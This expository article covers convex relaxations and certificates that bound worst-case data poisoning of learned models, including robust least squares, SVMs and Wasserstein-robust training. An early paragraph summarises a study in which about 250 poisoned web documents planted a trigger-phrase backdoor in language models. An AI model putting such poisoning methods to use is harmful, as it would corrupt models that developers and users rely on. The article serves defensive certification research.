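# Convex relaxations of worst-case data poisoning problems

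## The worst-case poisoning problem and how it is made convex

Machine learning fits a model to a training dataset D by adjusting the model's parameters θ to reduce the training loss L(θ; D), which adds up how badly the model does on each example in D. In least squares regression, an example (x, y) contributes (y − θᵀx)² to the loss. In a linear support vector machine, which sorts inputs into two classes labelled +1 and −1, it contributes the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), which is zero only when the model puts the example on the correct side of its boundary with enough margin that yθᵀx ≥ 1.

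Data poisoning means adding, altering or deleting training data to harm the trained model. Large language models learn from text that anyone can post on the web, so an attacker may not need access to the developer's machines. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (word fragments).

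An experiment of this kind can show that one attack works, but it does not bound the damage a stronger attack could do, even against a defence that has survived every attack tried so far. Bounding that damage requires treating the adversary's choice of data as an optimization problem and bounding its optimal value, called the worst-case value. This problem is usually nonconvex, so it can have many local optima, and a search that stops at one of them cannot rule out a better one elsewhere. The usual remedy is a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimal value is at least the worst-case value. If the relaxation is convex, standard solvers can find its global optimum, whose value is a certificate, meaning a proven upper bound on the damage.

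### One optimization problem inside another

Let F be the feasible set, meaning all the datasets D′ that the adversary could turn the clean data into. Let J(θ) be the adversary's objective, for instance the trained model's error on some test set. The worst-case value is then

p* = sup J(θ̂) over D′ in F, where θ̂ minimizes L(θ; D′) over θ.

This is a bilevel problem in which the adversary picks the data in the outer problem and the learner trains on them in the inner one. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same formulation for attacks on neural networks. If several θ minimize the training loss equally well, the convention that suits a certificate is to take the one that maximizes the adversary's objective.

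The feasible set varies between papers. In *MIBP-Cert* (2025), by Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, it can be any family of datasets described by linear, bilinear, logical or integer constraints, such as a cap on how far each feature moves, a cap on how many rows change, or a rule that exempts one class. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) gives a simpler example, a regression in which the attacker may perturb the response yᵢ of every training row within a total budget and aims for a high loss on clean validation data. When the adversary injects points, the budget is usually the poisoned fraction ε. Some papers define ε as the ratio of poisoned points to clean points, and others as the probability that an incoming point is poisoned.

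Even small cases are nonconvex. A regression with a single slope and no intercept has the solution θ̂ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². The slope is linear in the yᵢ, but if the adversary changes the xᵢ, the slope varies as a ratio with a quadratic denominator, and any J that depends on the slope depends on the xᵢ through that ratio.

### How hard the exact problem is

Complexity theory gives a precise way to describe this difficulty. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that one can check quickly. The class one level up, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an a such that, for every b, some easily checked statement is true?" Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP, so its hardest problems would stay hard even with a device that answered every NP question instantly. Bilevel problems have this form. The adversary asks whether there is a dataset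 D′ and a model θ with J(θ) ≥ W such that, for every other model θ′, L(θ; D′) ≤ L(θ′; D′).

How much harder the second layer makes the problem depends on the inner problem. When both levels are linear programs, *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming* (Sugishita and Carvalho, 2026) lists the decision problem as NP-complete, because one can quickly check whether an inner solution is optimal. It becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of inner variables, here the learner's parameters, is fixed. With whole-number variables at both levels, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the two players have exactly opposed objectives. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for polynomial objectives over boxes. A practical consequence of this hardness, which *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer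 Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) states for its own problem, is that nobody can rewrite such a problem as an ordinary mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers) of reasonable size unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ coincide.

The hardness result usually cited for poisoning concerns a different task. Lorenz and colleagues justify their approximations by writing that tight bounds on the final model are Σ₂ᵖ-hard to compute even for small neural networks, citing a theorem from Marro and Lombardi (2023), *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. The theorem is about deciding whether a network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, u), has any parameters that keep its prediction on one test input unchanged under every small change of that input. This problem has the form "there is a θ such that for every x′" and involves no training set. Its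 similarity to poisoning makes the same hardness plausible for a learner that finds the global minimum of a nonconvex training loss, but does not prove it.

Real training is not global minimization. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, replace the inner problem with θ̂ = M(D′), where M is one particular training run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of examples. Deciding whether some D′ in F pushes J above W is then in NP, at least with fixed-precision numbers, because one can check a given D′ by rerunning the training and computing J. This is one level below the bound quoted in MIBP-Cert, but the problem is still far from easy.

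Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study poisoning itself in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They seek the fewest training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives a chosen test point the attacker's target class, and they state that this problem is NP-complete. Their proof encodes the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a graph that touches every edge. Each node becomes a training point labelled −1 and each edge a point labelled +1, built so that an edge's point can keep its label only if the attacker flips the label of one of its two end nodes. As printed, the argument works only for classifiers without an intercept. With an intercept of −1 and every weight at 1/2, the classifier fits every label and gives the test point its target class without any flips. Adding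 n + 1 copies of the zero vector labelled +1, where n is the number of nodes, repairs the proof. Flipping all the copies would take more flips than any vertex cover requires, so the intercept must be nonnegative.

### Who moves last

One special case is easier to handle. Suppose the adversary wants the training loss itself to be high, so that J and L coincide. The bilevel problem shrinks to

sup over D′ of inf over θ of L(θ; D′),

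in which the adversary commits to the data and the learner retrains on them. Reversing the order gives

inf over θ of sup over D′ of L(θ; D′),

in which the learner commits to a model and the adversary answers with the data that are worst for that model.

The second value is never below the first. Take any dataset D₀ in F and any model θ₀. Then

inf over θ of L(θ; D₀) ≤ L(θ₀; D₀) ≤ sup over D′ of L(θ₀; D′).

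The left end does not depend on θ₀ and the right end does not depend on D₀, so the inequality still holds after taking the supremum over D₀ on the left and the infimum over θ₀ on the right. This proves the claim. The adversary therefore does at least as well by moving last as by moving first.

A toy example shows the size of the effect. An adversary writes three labels, each +1 or −1, and the learner fits a single constant θ with loss Σ(yᵢ − θ)². If the learner retrains, θ becomes the mean of the labels and the loss is 3 − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)²/3. The adversary does best with two labels of one sign and one of the other, which gives a loss of 8/3. If the learner instead commits to θ first, the adversary gives every label the opposite sign, and the loss is 3(1 + |θ|)². The learner's best choice is θ = 0, which gives a loss of 3. With n labels, the two losses are n − 1/n and n if n is odd, and both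 are n if n is even. They differ for odd n because the adversary cannot split the labels evenly, and the difference shrinks as n grows.

The reversed order is attractive because the adversary's problem is often simple for a fixed θ. An adversary who adds points, for example, only has to find the single worst one and repeat it. If the loss is convex in θ for each dataset, its supremum over datasets is also convex in θ, however irregular F is, so the outer minimization is a convex problem. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bases its certificates on this exchange, for learners who first filter out outliers. It replaces the adversary's real objective with the training loss, using the fact that losses are nonnegative, so the loss on the clean points is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned points together. This bound is nearly tight if the model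 ends up fitting the poisoned points well, and loose if it does not.

Some learners do commit first. A learner who minimizes the worst loss over all of F, instead of the loss on the data as received, faces the second problem directly, so the value of that problem is the true answer for that learner.

### Attacks from below, relaxations from above

Since p* is a supremum over F, any single dataset in F gives a lower bound. One poisons the data in that way, trains, and measures J. The attack may come from gradient ascent, from a guess, or from rounding the solution of a relaxation, and the bound holds regardless. A relaxation bounds p* from the other side, because a supremum over a larger set cannot be smaller. The two together bracket the truth:

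J after some attack ≤ p* ≤ value of a relaxation.

A mixed-integer formulation produces both attacks and certificates in the same computation. Sosnin and colleagues point out that every feasible solution their solver finds is a working attack, and that every bound it proves is a valid certificate, even if time runs out. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, plot the two against each other for models that learn from a stream of data.

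The width of the bracket is the sum of two errors: the relaxation gap, which is the relaxation's value minus p*, and the amount by which the attack falls short of p*. A relaxation is exact if its gap is zero and tight if its gap is small. Both errors are small when the bracket is narrow. A wide bracket can result from a loose relaxation, a weak attack, or both, and it is not evidence that a model is in danger.

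When the quantity of interest is a minimum, an attack gives an upper bound and a relaxation gives a lower bound. Gupta and colleagues look for the smallest number of label flips. In a dataset of handwritten digits, they found an image of a 0 that a linear classifier can classify as a 4 after two of thousands of training labels change. To get a lower bound, they split the training set into parts, find the minimum for each part, and add the results. This is a relaxation because it drops the requirement that all parts share one classifier, so the sum cannot exceed the true minimum.

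### Duality, the S-lemma and the Schur complement

Suppose the adversary maximizes f₀(x) over all x that satisfy fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, m. Pick multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0. At every permitted x the terms λᵢfᵢ(x) are nonnegative, so adding them cannot lower the objective, and removing the constraints afterwards cannot lower the supremum:

sup over permitted x of f₀(x) ≤ sup over all x of [f₀(x) + Σλᵢfᵢ(x)].

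The right-hand side is the Lagrangian dual function. It is convex in λ, and minimizing it gives the best bound of this kind. Every λ gives a valid bound, so stopping the solver early still gives a valid but looser certificate. In the reversed order of play, duality also turns the adversary's supremum into an infimum over λ, which merges with the learner's infimum over θ into a single minimization.

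The dual becomes a concrete program when all the functions are quadratic. Write a matrix row by row with semicolons between the rows, and write A ⪰ 0 if the symmetric matrix A has no negative eigenvalues. A quadratic xᵀPx + qᵀx + r is nonnegative for every x exactly when

[P, q/2; qᵀ/2, r] ⪰ 0.

To certify that f₀ never exceeds γ, it suffices to find λ ≥ 0 for which γ − f₀(x) − Σλᵢfᵢ(x) is nonnegative everywhere. This is equivalent to requiring that a matrix whose entries are linear in γ and λ be positive semidefinite. Minimizing γ under this condition is a semidefinite program (SDP). SDPs are conic programs, which are convex problems with a linear objective, linear constraints, and variables confined to a cone. *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (Park and Boyd, 2017) derives the corresponding SDP for minimization problems.

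In general the dual value lies above the true one. By the S-lemma, however, the dual is exact if there is only one constraint f₁(x) ≥ 0, the objective and f₁ are both quadratic, and some point satisfies f₁(x) > 0. Neither function needs to be convex.

A small case shows this at work. A model misses a training value by a > 0, and the adversary may add a shift δ to the miss, with δ² ≤ r² and r > 0, in order to make (a + δ)² large. Maximizing a convex function is a nonconvex problem, though in this instance the answer is plainly (a + r)². The certificate needs γ − (a + δ)² − λ(r² − δ²) ≥ 0 for every δ, that is,

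[λ − 1, −a; −a, γ − a² − λr²] ⪰ 0.

The Schur complement turns this condition into an ordinary inequality. If the block A has only positive eigenvalues, then [A, b; bᵀ, c] ⪰ 0 holds exactly when c ≥ bᵀA⁻¹b. Here, for λ > 1, the condition becomes γ ≥ a² + λr² + a²/(λ − 1). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 1 + a/r, where it equals (a + r)², so the relaxation gap is zero. In larger problems the Schur complement is mostly used in the other direction, to replace a bound on a nonlinear term such as bᵀA⁻¹b with a linear condition on a bigger matrix, which an SDP solver accepts.

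### Lifting products into a matrix

A second constraint can break exactness, and poisoning problems usually have one constraint per row or per point. Another way to reach a convex program is lifting, which collects the inner products of k vectors v₁, …, vₖ in d dimensions, such as the parameters and some poisoned points, in a k × k matrix G with entries Gᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀvⱼ. Any objective or constraint that involves the vectors only through these products is linear in G. A matrix G has this form exactly when G ⪰ 0 and its rank is at most d. The rank condition is the only nonconvex part, and dropping it leaves an SDP.

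If d is at least k, dropping the rank condition changes nothing, because no k × k matrix has a rank above k. The condition matters most when d = 1. The vectors are then numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and the matrix of products, now written X, equals xxᵀ and has rank one. The relaxation, usually called the Shor relaxation, requires only that X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0, which by the Schur complement is the same as [X, x; xᵀ, 1] ⪰ 0. For variables that must be 0 or 1, the identity xᵢ² = xᵢ adds the linear constraints Xᵢᵢ = xᵢ, as *On the Singularity Degree of Shor Relaxations for 0-1 Programs* (2026) sets out. Park and Boyd show that the lifted SDP and the Lagrangian SDP are duals of each other, with equal values under mild conditions. Lifting is therefore also exact in the S-lemma's case, but *KKT-based primal-dual exactness conditions for the Shor relaxation* (2020) notes that it is not always exact for other sets of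 quadratic constraints.

In the three-label example, dropping the rank condition raises the maximum loss from 8/3 to 3. The loss after retraining is 3 minus a third of the sum of all entries of yyᵀ, whose diagonal entries are 1. Without the rank condition, yyᵀ can be replaced by the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, which has no negative eigenvalue. Its entries sum to zero, so the loss is 3. This matrix has rank two and contains the inner products of three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so no choice of three ±1 labels can produce it.

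Park and Boyd reproduce a theorem of Nesterov that bounds the relaxation's error in advance. When yᵀWy is maximized over vectors y of signs, with W ⪰ 0, the SDP's value is at most π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the true maximum. The theorem applies to least squares with labels of ±1, because the loss after refitting is yᵀ(I − H)y, where H is the matrix that projects the labels onto the fitted values. If the adversary may flip every label, the certificate therefore overstates the worst-case training loss after refitting by at most 57%. The theorem does not cover the case where the number of flips is limited, because the limit adds a constraint.

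### Switches and products

Many attacks involve a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to corrupt row i. An auxiliary variable sᵢ, equal to 0 or 1, can stand for the choice, and big-M constraints connect it to the rest of the problem. If all permitted values of a feature lie between ℓ and h, then

xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + ℓsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + hsᵢ

holds the poisoned feature x̃ᵢ to its clean value xᵢ when sᵢ = 0 and frees it when sᵢ = 1, while Σsᵢ ≤ n caps the number of corrupted rows. The same device encodes z = max(0, u), and with it a ReLU unit or a hinge loss, given known bounds −M ≤ u ≤ M:

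z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ Ms, z ≤ u + M(1 − s).

These constraints are exact when s is restricted to 0 or 1. The problem is then a mixed-integer program, which solvers handle by branching on the whole-number variables and bounding each branch with a relaxation in which s may be any number from 0 to 1. The relaxation gets looser as M grows. At u = 0 the true z is 0, but s = 1/2 permits any z up to M/2. In the label-flipping program of Gupta and colleagues, a training point that lies on the wrong side by a margin of 1 should count as one flip, but with M = 1000 and fractional switches it counts as about a thousandth of one. Much of the practical work on such programs is proving that smaller values of M are valid before the main solve begins.

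The remaining obstacle is a product of two unknowns, such as a switch times a parameter. Suppose a ≤ u ≤ b and c ≤ v ≤ d, and let the auxiliary variable w stand for uv. The differences u − a, b − u, v − c and d − v are all nonnegative, so each product of a u-difference with a v-difference is nonnegative too. Multiplying out and writing w for uv gives four linear inequalities, the McCormick envelope:

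w ≥ av + cu − ac
w ≥ bv + du − bd
w ≤ bv + cu − bc
w ≤ av + du − ad

For w = qθ with q in [0, 1] and θ in [−1, 1], the inequalities are w ≥ −q, w ≥ θ + q − 1, w ≤ θ − q + 1 and w ≤ q. They force w = 0 when q = 0 and w = θ when q = 1, so the envelope is exact when the switch q is either 0 or 1. At q = 1/2 and θ = 0, they allow any w in [−1/2, 1/2], although the product is 0.

No other convex relaxation of this single product is tighter. The point (q, θ, w) = (1/2, 0, 1/2) lies midway between (0, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which both satisfy w = qθ, so every convex relaxation must contain it. The only ways to reduce the error are to branch on q or to shrink the ranges. At the centre of the box, the interval for w has length (b − a)(d − c)/2, so halving the known range of θ halves the error. In a program with one such product for every training example, the errors can all raise the adversary's objective.

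## Small shifts of every training row: regression and classification

The relaxation gap disappears when the learner fits a linear model and the adversary, after seeing that model, can move each training row by any amount within a budget on total movement. The worst-case loss then has a closed form, which a conic program can minimize exactly.

### Robust least squares

Put the features of n training rows in a matrix A and their responses in a vector b, so that a model θ leaves the residual Aθ − b. The adversary adds a matrix Δ to [A b], the matrix with b as its last column, subject to ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ. The Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so all rows draw on the same budget. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimize the largest residual norm that such an adversary can force, which for a fixed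 θ is

‖Aθ − b‖ + ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1).

To see why, let z be the vector θ with −1 appended, so that ‖z‖ = √(‖θ‖² + 1). After the shift, the residual is (Aθ − b) + Δz. By the triangle inequality and the bound ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F‖z‖, its norm is at most the value given by the formula. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of Aθ − b. The shift Δ = ρuzᵀ/‖z‖ attains this value because Δz then points in the same direction as Aθ − b. Under this shift, each row moves parallel to z by a distance proportional to its own residual, so a row that the model fits perfectly does not move.

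The learner can therefore minimize t₁ + ρt₂ over θ and two auxiliary variables, subject to ‖Aθ − b‖ ≤ t₁ and ‖z‖ ≤ t₂. Each constraint requires a number to be at least the length of a vector, which defines a second-order cone. No step enlarged the adversary's feasible set, so the program's value is the true worst case for the best θ.

For example, we can fit a slope without an intercept to two rows that both have the feature 1, with responses 1 and 3. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 2 and a residual of √2 ≈ 1.41, which an adversary with ρ = 1 can raise to √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65. The robust program gives a slope of about 1.32. Its residual is higher on the clean data, at 1.71, but lower in the worst case, at about 3.37.

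If the residual is not zero, setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives (AᵀA + μI)θ = Aᵀb, with μ = ρ‖Aθ − b‖/√(‖θ‖² + 1). This is ridge (or Tikhonov) regression, which is least squares with a penalty μ‖θ‖². Practitioners usually choose μ by trial and error, but here the adversary's budget determines it (in the example, μ ≈ 1.03). El Ghaoui and Lebret estimate that the whole computation takes about as much work as one singular value decomposition of A. *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues, 1997) solves a similar problem with prior bounds on the data errors. It contrasts this with total least squares, which finds the smallest change to the data that makes the fit perfect, with no prior bound on that change.

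The penalty depends on how the adversary's budget is defined. If column j of A may move by at most cⱼ, the adversary can align every column's shift with the residual, so the worst case is ‖Aθ − b‖ + Σcⱼ|θⱼ|. The sum is the penalty of the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor develop this connection in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. If instead each row has its own budget δ, row i's worst residual is its clean absolute residual plus δ√(‖θ‖² + 1). This is also exact, because shifting one row doesn't limit how far another can shift.

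### When a few unknowns move all the rows

Sometimes the adversary cannot move the rows freely. For example, miscalibrating a few sensors shifts many entries of A in a fixed pattern. Let A = A₀ + ΣuⱼAⱼ and b = b₀ + Σuⱼbⱼ, where the adversary chooses u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The residual is then Pu + q, where q = A₀θ − b₀ and the columns of P are Aⱼθ − bⱼ.

The adversary maximizes ‖Pu + q‖² subject to the single constraint 1 − uᵀu ≥ 0. By the S-lemma, the maximum is the smallest λ + t for which λuᵀu + t − ‖Pu + q‖² is nonnegative for every u. As a matrix condition, this is

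[λI, 0; 0, t] − [P, q]ᵀ[P, q] ⪰ 0.

The Schur complement turns this into a condition that is linear in θ, λ and t together:

[I, P, q; Pᵀ, λI, 0; qᵀ, 0, t] ⪰ 0.

A single SDP thus finds the robust fit and the square of its worst-case residual.

Exactness here depends on u lying in one ball or ellipsoid. If each uⱼ has its own range, the S-lemma no longer applies because there is one constraint per unknown. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, state that the robust problem is NP-hard for boxes and for intersections of ellipsoids, and give an SDP that approximates it. Separate budgets for each row avoided this problem only because each affected a single residual. El Ghaoui and Lebret's SDP also gives only an upper bound when A and b depend on u through ratios of polynomials.

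### Regularized support vector machines

For classification, let the adversary move the features of row i by δᵢ, with Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c, and leave the labels alone. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove that the worst total hinge loss of a linear classifier is

Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢθᵀxᵢ) + c‖θ‖_*,

if no linear classifier separates the training data. The dual norm ‖θ‖_* is the largest value of θᵀδ over shifts with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, and for Euclidean length it is again Euclidean length. An intercept changes nothing, because the adversary cannot shift it.

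The upper bound holds because a shift δᵢ lowers the margin yᵢθᵀxᵢ by at most ‖θ‖_*‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the margin falls. To reach the bound, the adversary needs a row where the loss rises by exactly as much as the margin falls. If the data are not separable, every classifier misclassifies some row, and the adversary can use the whole budget on that row.

The equality fails when the data are separable. A row with a margin of 3 has zero hinge loss, and it still has zero loss after a shift that lowers the margin to 2, but the penalty adds 1 for that shift. The regularized loss is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Xu and colleagues note that this happens with Gaussian kernels, which map the data into a space where they are always separable.

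The size of the penalty also depends on the rows sharing one budget. The smallest set that contains all these shifts and treats the rows independently lets each of the n rows move by c, so the penalty's coefficient can grow to nc. Xu and colleagues consider that far too conservative, and give this as one reason why ordinary regularized classifiers often outperform classifiers built to resist independent shifts. The usual support vector machine penalizes the squared norm instead, but it gives the same classifier if its coefficient is chosen suitably.

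### Moving the whole distribution

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning also lets the adversary split a row into fragments and move each fragment separately. The method treats the training data as a distribution with weight 1/n on each row. The Wasserstein distance from this distribution to another distribution Q is the smallest average distance the weight must move to turn one into the other, and the adversary may choose any Q within distance ρ.

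*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) applies this to the log loss ℓ(x, y) = log(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)). The distance from (xᵢ, yᵢ) to (x, y) is ‖x − xᵢ‖, plus κ if the label flips. For each row, the adversary chooses a distribution Qᵢ over the points where the row's weight ends up. The average loss and the average distance moved are both linear in the Qᵢ, so for a fixed θ the adversary's problem is a linear program with infinitely many variables.

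Its dual has two kinds of auxiliary variable. One is λ ≥ 0, the multiplier on the transport budget, and the others are s₁, …, sₙ, one for each requirement that Qᵢ have total weight 1. The dual is to minimize λρ + (1/n)Σsᵢ subject to

ℓ(x, y) − λ‖x − xᵢ‖ − λκ·[y ≠ yᵢ] ≤ sᵢ for every x, y and i,

where the bracket is 1 if the label flips and 0 otherwise. One can read λ as the price of transport and sᵢ as the most the adversary can net from row i at that price. As in any Lagrangian dual, every feasible λ and s give an upper bound, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the best such bound is exact for every ρ > 0. Their proof extends a duality theorem from *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) to data that mix continuous features with discrete labels.

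There is still one constraint for every possible x. The log loss never changes faster than the margin, so moving the features by a distance D gains at most ‖θ‖_*D and costs λD. If λ ≥ ‖θ‖_*, moving never pays, and only x = xᵢ matters. If λ < ‖θ‖_*, moving ever farther in the worst direction gains without limit, and no finite sᵢ suffices. This leaves the convex program

minimize λρ + (1/n)Σsᵢ over θ, λ and s, subject to
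ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ sᵢ,
ℓ(xᵢ, −yᵢ) − λκ ≤ sᵢ,
‖θ‖_* ≤ λ.

As κ grows, the second constraint drops out, λ equals ‖θ‖_*, and the program becomes logistic regression with the penalty ρ‖θ‖_*. For finite κ, flipping row i's label raises its log loss by exactly its margin, so the adversary gains from flips only on rows whose margin exceeds λκ, which are the rows the model classifies most confidently. The same derivation works for the hinge loss, which also never changes faster than the margin, and gives a second-order cone program when the distance is Euclidean.

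The Wasserstein bound allows rows to be split, so it is slightly loose for an adversary who must move each row whole. With fixed labels, this adversary can spend the entire budget on the row with the smallest margin m. The average log loss is then below the Wasserstein value by less than log(1 + eᵐ)/n, which is under 0.7/n if the model misclassifies some row. For the hinge loss, the gap is at most max(0, m − 1)/n. This is zero for non-separable data, which agrees with Xu and colleagues.

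Squared loss needs a different distance. Moving a fragment of weight w a distance D uses wD of the budget but can add loss on the order of wD², so moving small enough fragments far enough makes the worst-case loss infinite. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) excludes Wasserstein distances of order below 2 for this reason. At order 2, the budget ρ limits the root-mean-square distance moved. If the responses can move along with the features, the worst root-mean-square residual is the clean one plus ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1). This is the 1997 formula for matrices with the budget rescaled by √n, so the adversary gains nothing by splitting rows.

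An exact worst-case value can still leave a model's actual error very uncertain. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also use linear programs to compute upper and lower bounds on a fixed classifier's error rate. On Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, a radius of about 0.05 gave an interval that contained the true error rate with 95% probability, but the interval ran from 0 to 19%.

### If the learner retrains

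The adversary moves last in all of these programs, which suits changes made after training, such as altered test inputs. For a learner who retrains on poisoned data, the programs' guarantees depend on the poisoner's aim and the training method.

If the poisoner only wants a high training loss, the robust value is an upper bound on the loss they can cause, and for least squares with a shared budget the bound is exact. In the two-row example, the worst shift against the robust slope of 1.32 moves the points (1, 1) and (1, 3) to roughly (1.15, 0.89) and (0.22, 3.59). Ordinary least squares on the shifted points gives the same slope, with a residual norm of 3.37. The slopes match whenever the robust fit leaves a nonzero residual. The worst shift against that fit is then unique, so at the robust θ the derivative of the worst-case formula equals the derivative of the residual norm on the shifted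 data. Both are zero, and since the residual norm is convex in θ, retraining on the shifted data returns the same model. The poisoner therefore gains nothing by choosing the shift after the model is fixed.

A poisoner usually wants errors on clean data, and 3.37 does not bound those errors. With the same budget of 1, the adversary can shrink both features from 1 to about 0.29. Ordinary least squares then gives a slope of 6.83, which has a residual of 6.97 on the clean data. As the budget approaches √2, the adversary can shrink the features toward zero, and the slope grows without limit.

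The robust program becomes useful again if the learner runs it on the poisoned data. If the poisoner moved the data by at most ρ, the clean data lie within ρ of what the learner received, so they are among the datasets the learner optimized against. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses this to guarantee performance on clean data after Wasserstein-robust training. In the example, robust training on the shrunken features gives a slope of 0.39 and a certified upper bound of 4.09 on the clean residual, which is actually 2.68.

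That certificate depends on the data received, but one can also compute a bound in advance that covers every attack. Every dataset within ρ of the poisoned data is within 2ρ of the clean data, so solving the robust program on the clean data with radius 2ρ gives an upper bound on the clean residual of any learner who trains robustly with radius ρ. In this example the bound is 4.76. Shifting the features by −b/√10 instead of shrinking them raises the robust learner's clean residual to 2.86, so its worst-case clean residual is between 2.86 and 4.76. This range is wide, but the clean residual of plain least squares exceeds 4.76 under the first attack.

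Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove the corresponding guarantee for classifiers when every row may move by a fixed distance, and note that it fails if the learner assumes a smaller distance than the attacker uses. They also give a Gaussian example with one strong feature, whose mean equals the label, and many weak features, whose means are η times the label. With η = 0.01, unit variances and 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is right 92% of the time. Shifting each weak feature by 0.02 reverses its correlation with the label, and the best classifier for the shifted data is right on clean data 50% of the time. The best robust linear classifier for the shifted data ignores the weak features and is right 84% of the time.

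Minimizing the worst-case loss is also not always the best way to train on shifted data, because a high worst-case loss may reflect noise that no model could avoid. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) instead measure regret, which is the loss on the target data minus the loss of the best linear model for those data. Their learner is given only a source distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the target. Plain least squares can have unlimited regret, as the shrinking features suggest. The best achievable rate is proportional to ρ² times a condition number, which grows with the size of the true coefficients and with the noise relative to the weakest direction of the features.

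Wasserstein-robust regression achieves this rate when there are few responses. With p features and k responses, its worst case can be higher by a factor of order √min(p, k) or more. Two other methods achieve the rate in general. One minimizes the worst-case regret itself, for which Nietert and Kuhn derive an exact convex program. The other adds a penalty to the squared loss, equal to ρ² times the square of the coefficient matrix's largest singular value. For a single response, this is ordinary ridge regression with penalty weight ρ².

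### Small shifts and outliers together

Wasserstein budgets suit many small shifts much better than a few large ones. Moving one row in a thousand by a distance of 1,000 gives the same average distance as moving every row by 1. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) points out that outliers therefore require a large radius, and it adopts a distance that allows changes to the reference distribution but penalizes them. Total variation distance is instead poorly suited to many small shifts, because it measures how much of the weight differs and ignores how far it moved. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) explains that it can reach its maximum of 1 however small the shifts are.

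Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a single ball allowing both small shifts and replaced rows handles training outliers badly. Let ε be the fraction of training rows that the adversary replaces. As the shift radius goes to zero, the worst case over this ball concentrates on the 1 − ε fraction of rows with the highest losses. The learner then discounts the rows with the lowest losses and keeps the outliers.

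The trouble again comes from the order of events. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) distinguishes shifts after the learner's decision, which call for pessimism, from contamination before it, which the learner can try to undo. To undo it, the learner solves a min-min problem, choosing both the model and the most favourable clean distribution consistent with the data. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) takes this approach, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that such optimistic problems recover many estimators from robust statistics.

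Li and colleagues treat corruption and distribution shift as two separate stages. The adversary first replaces an ε-fraction of the training rows with arbitrary points, and after training the clean distribution shifts by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance. For losses such as the hinge and log loss, the second stage reduces to the penalty ρ‖θ‖_*, as above, so the learner must minimize a regularized loss over the clean data without knowing which rows are clean. Their algorithm gives each row a bounded dual weight, so the features enter the model's update only through a weighted average. It replaces that average with a robust estimate of the mean, which a few extreme rows cannot move far.

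If the features' variance is at most σ² in every direction, then with high probability the result is within a constant times σ‖θ*‖√ε of the optimal robust loss, where θ* is the optimal model. The bound does not grow with the number of features, but the required sample size does. Because the guarantee is about sampling from a distribution and its constant is unspecified, it does not give a numerical certificate for a particular dataset.

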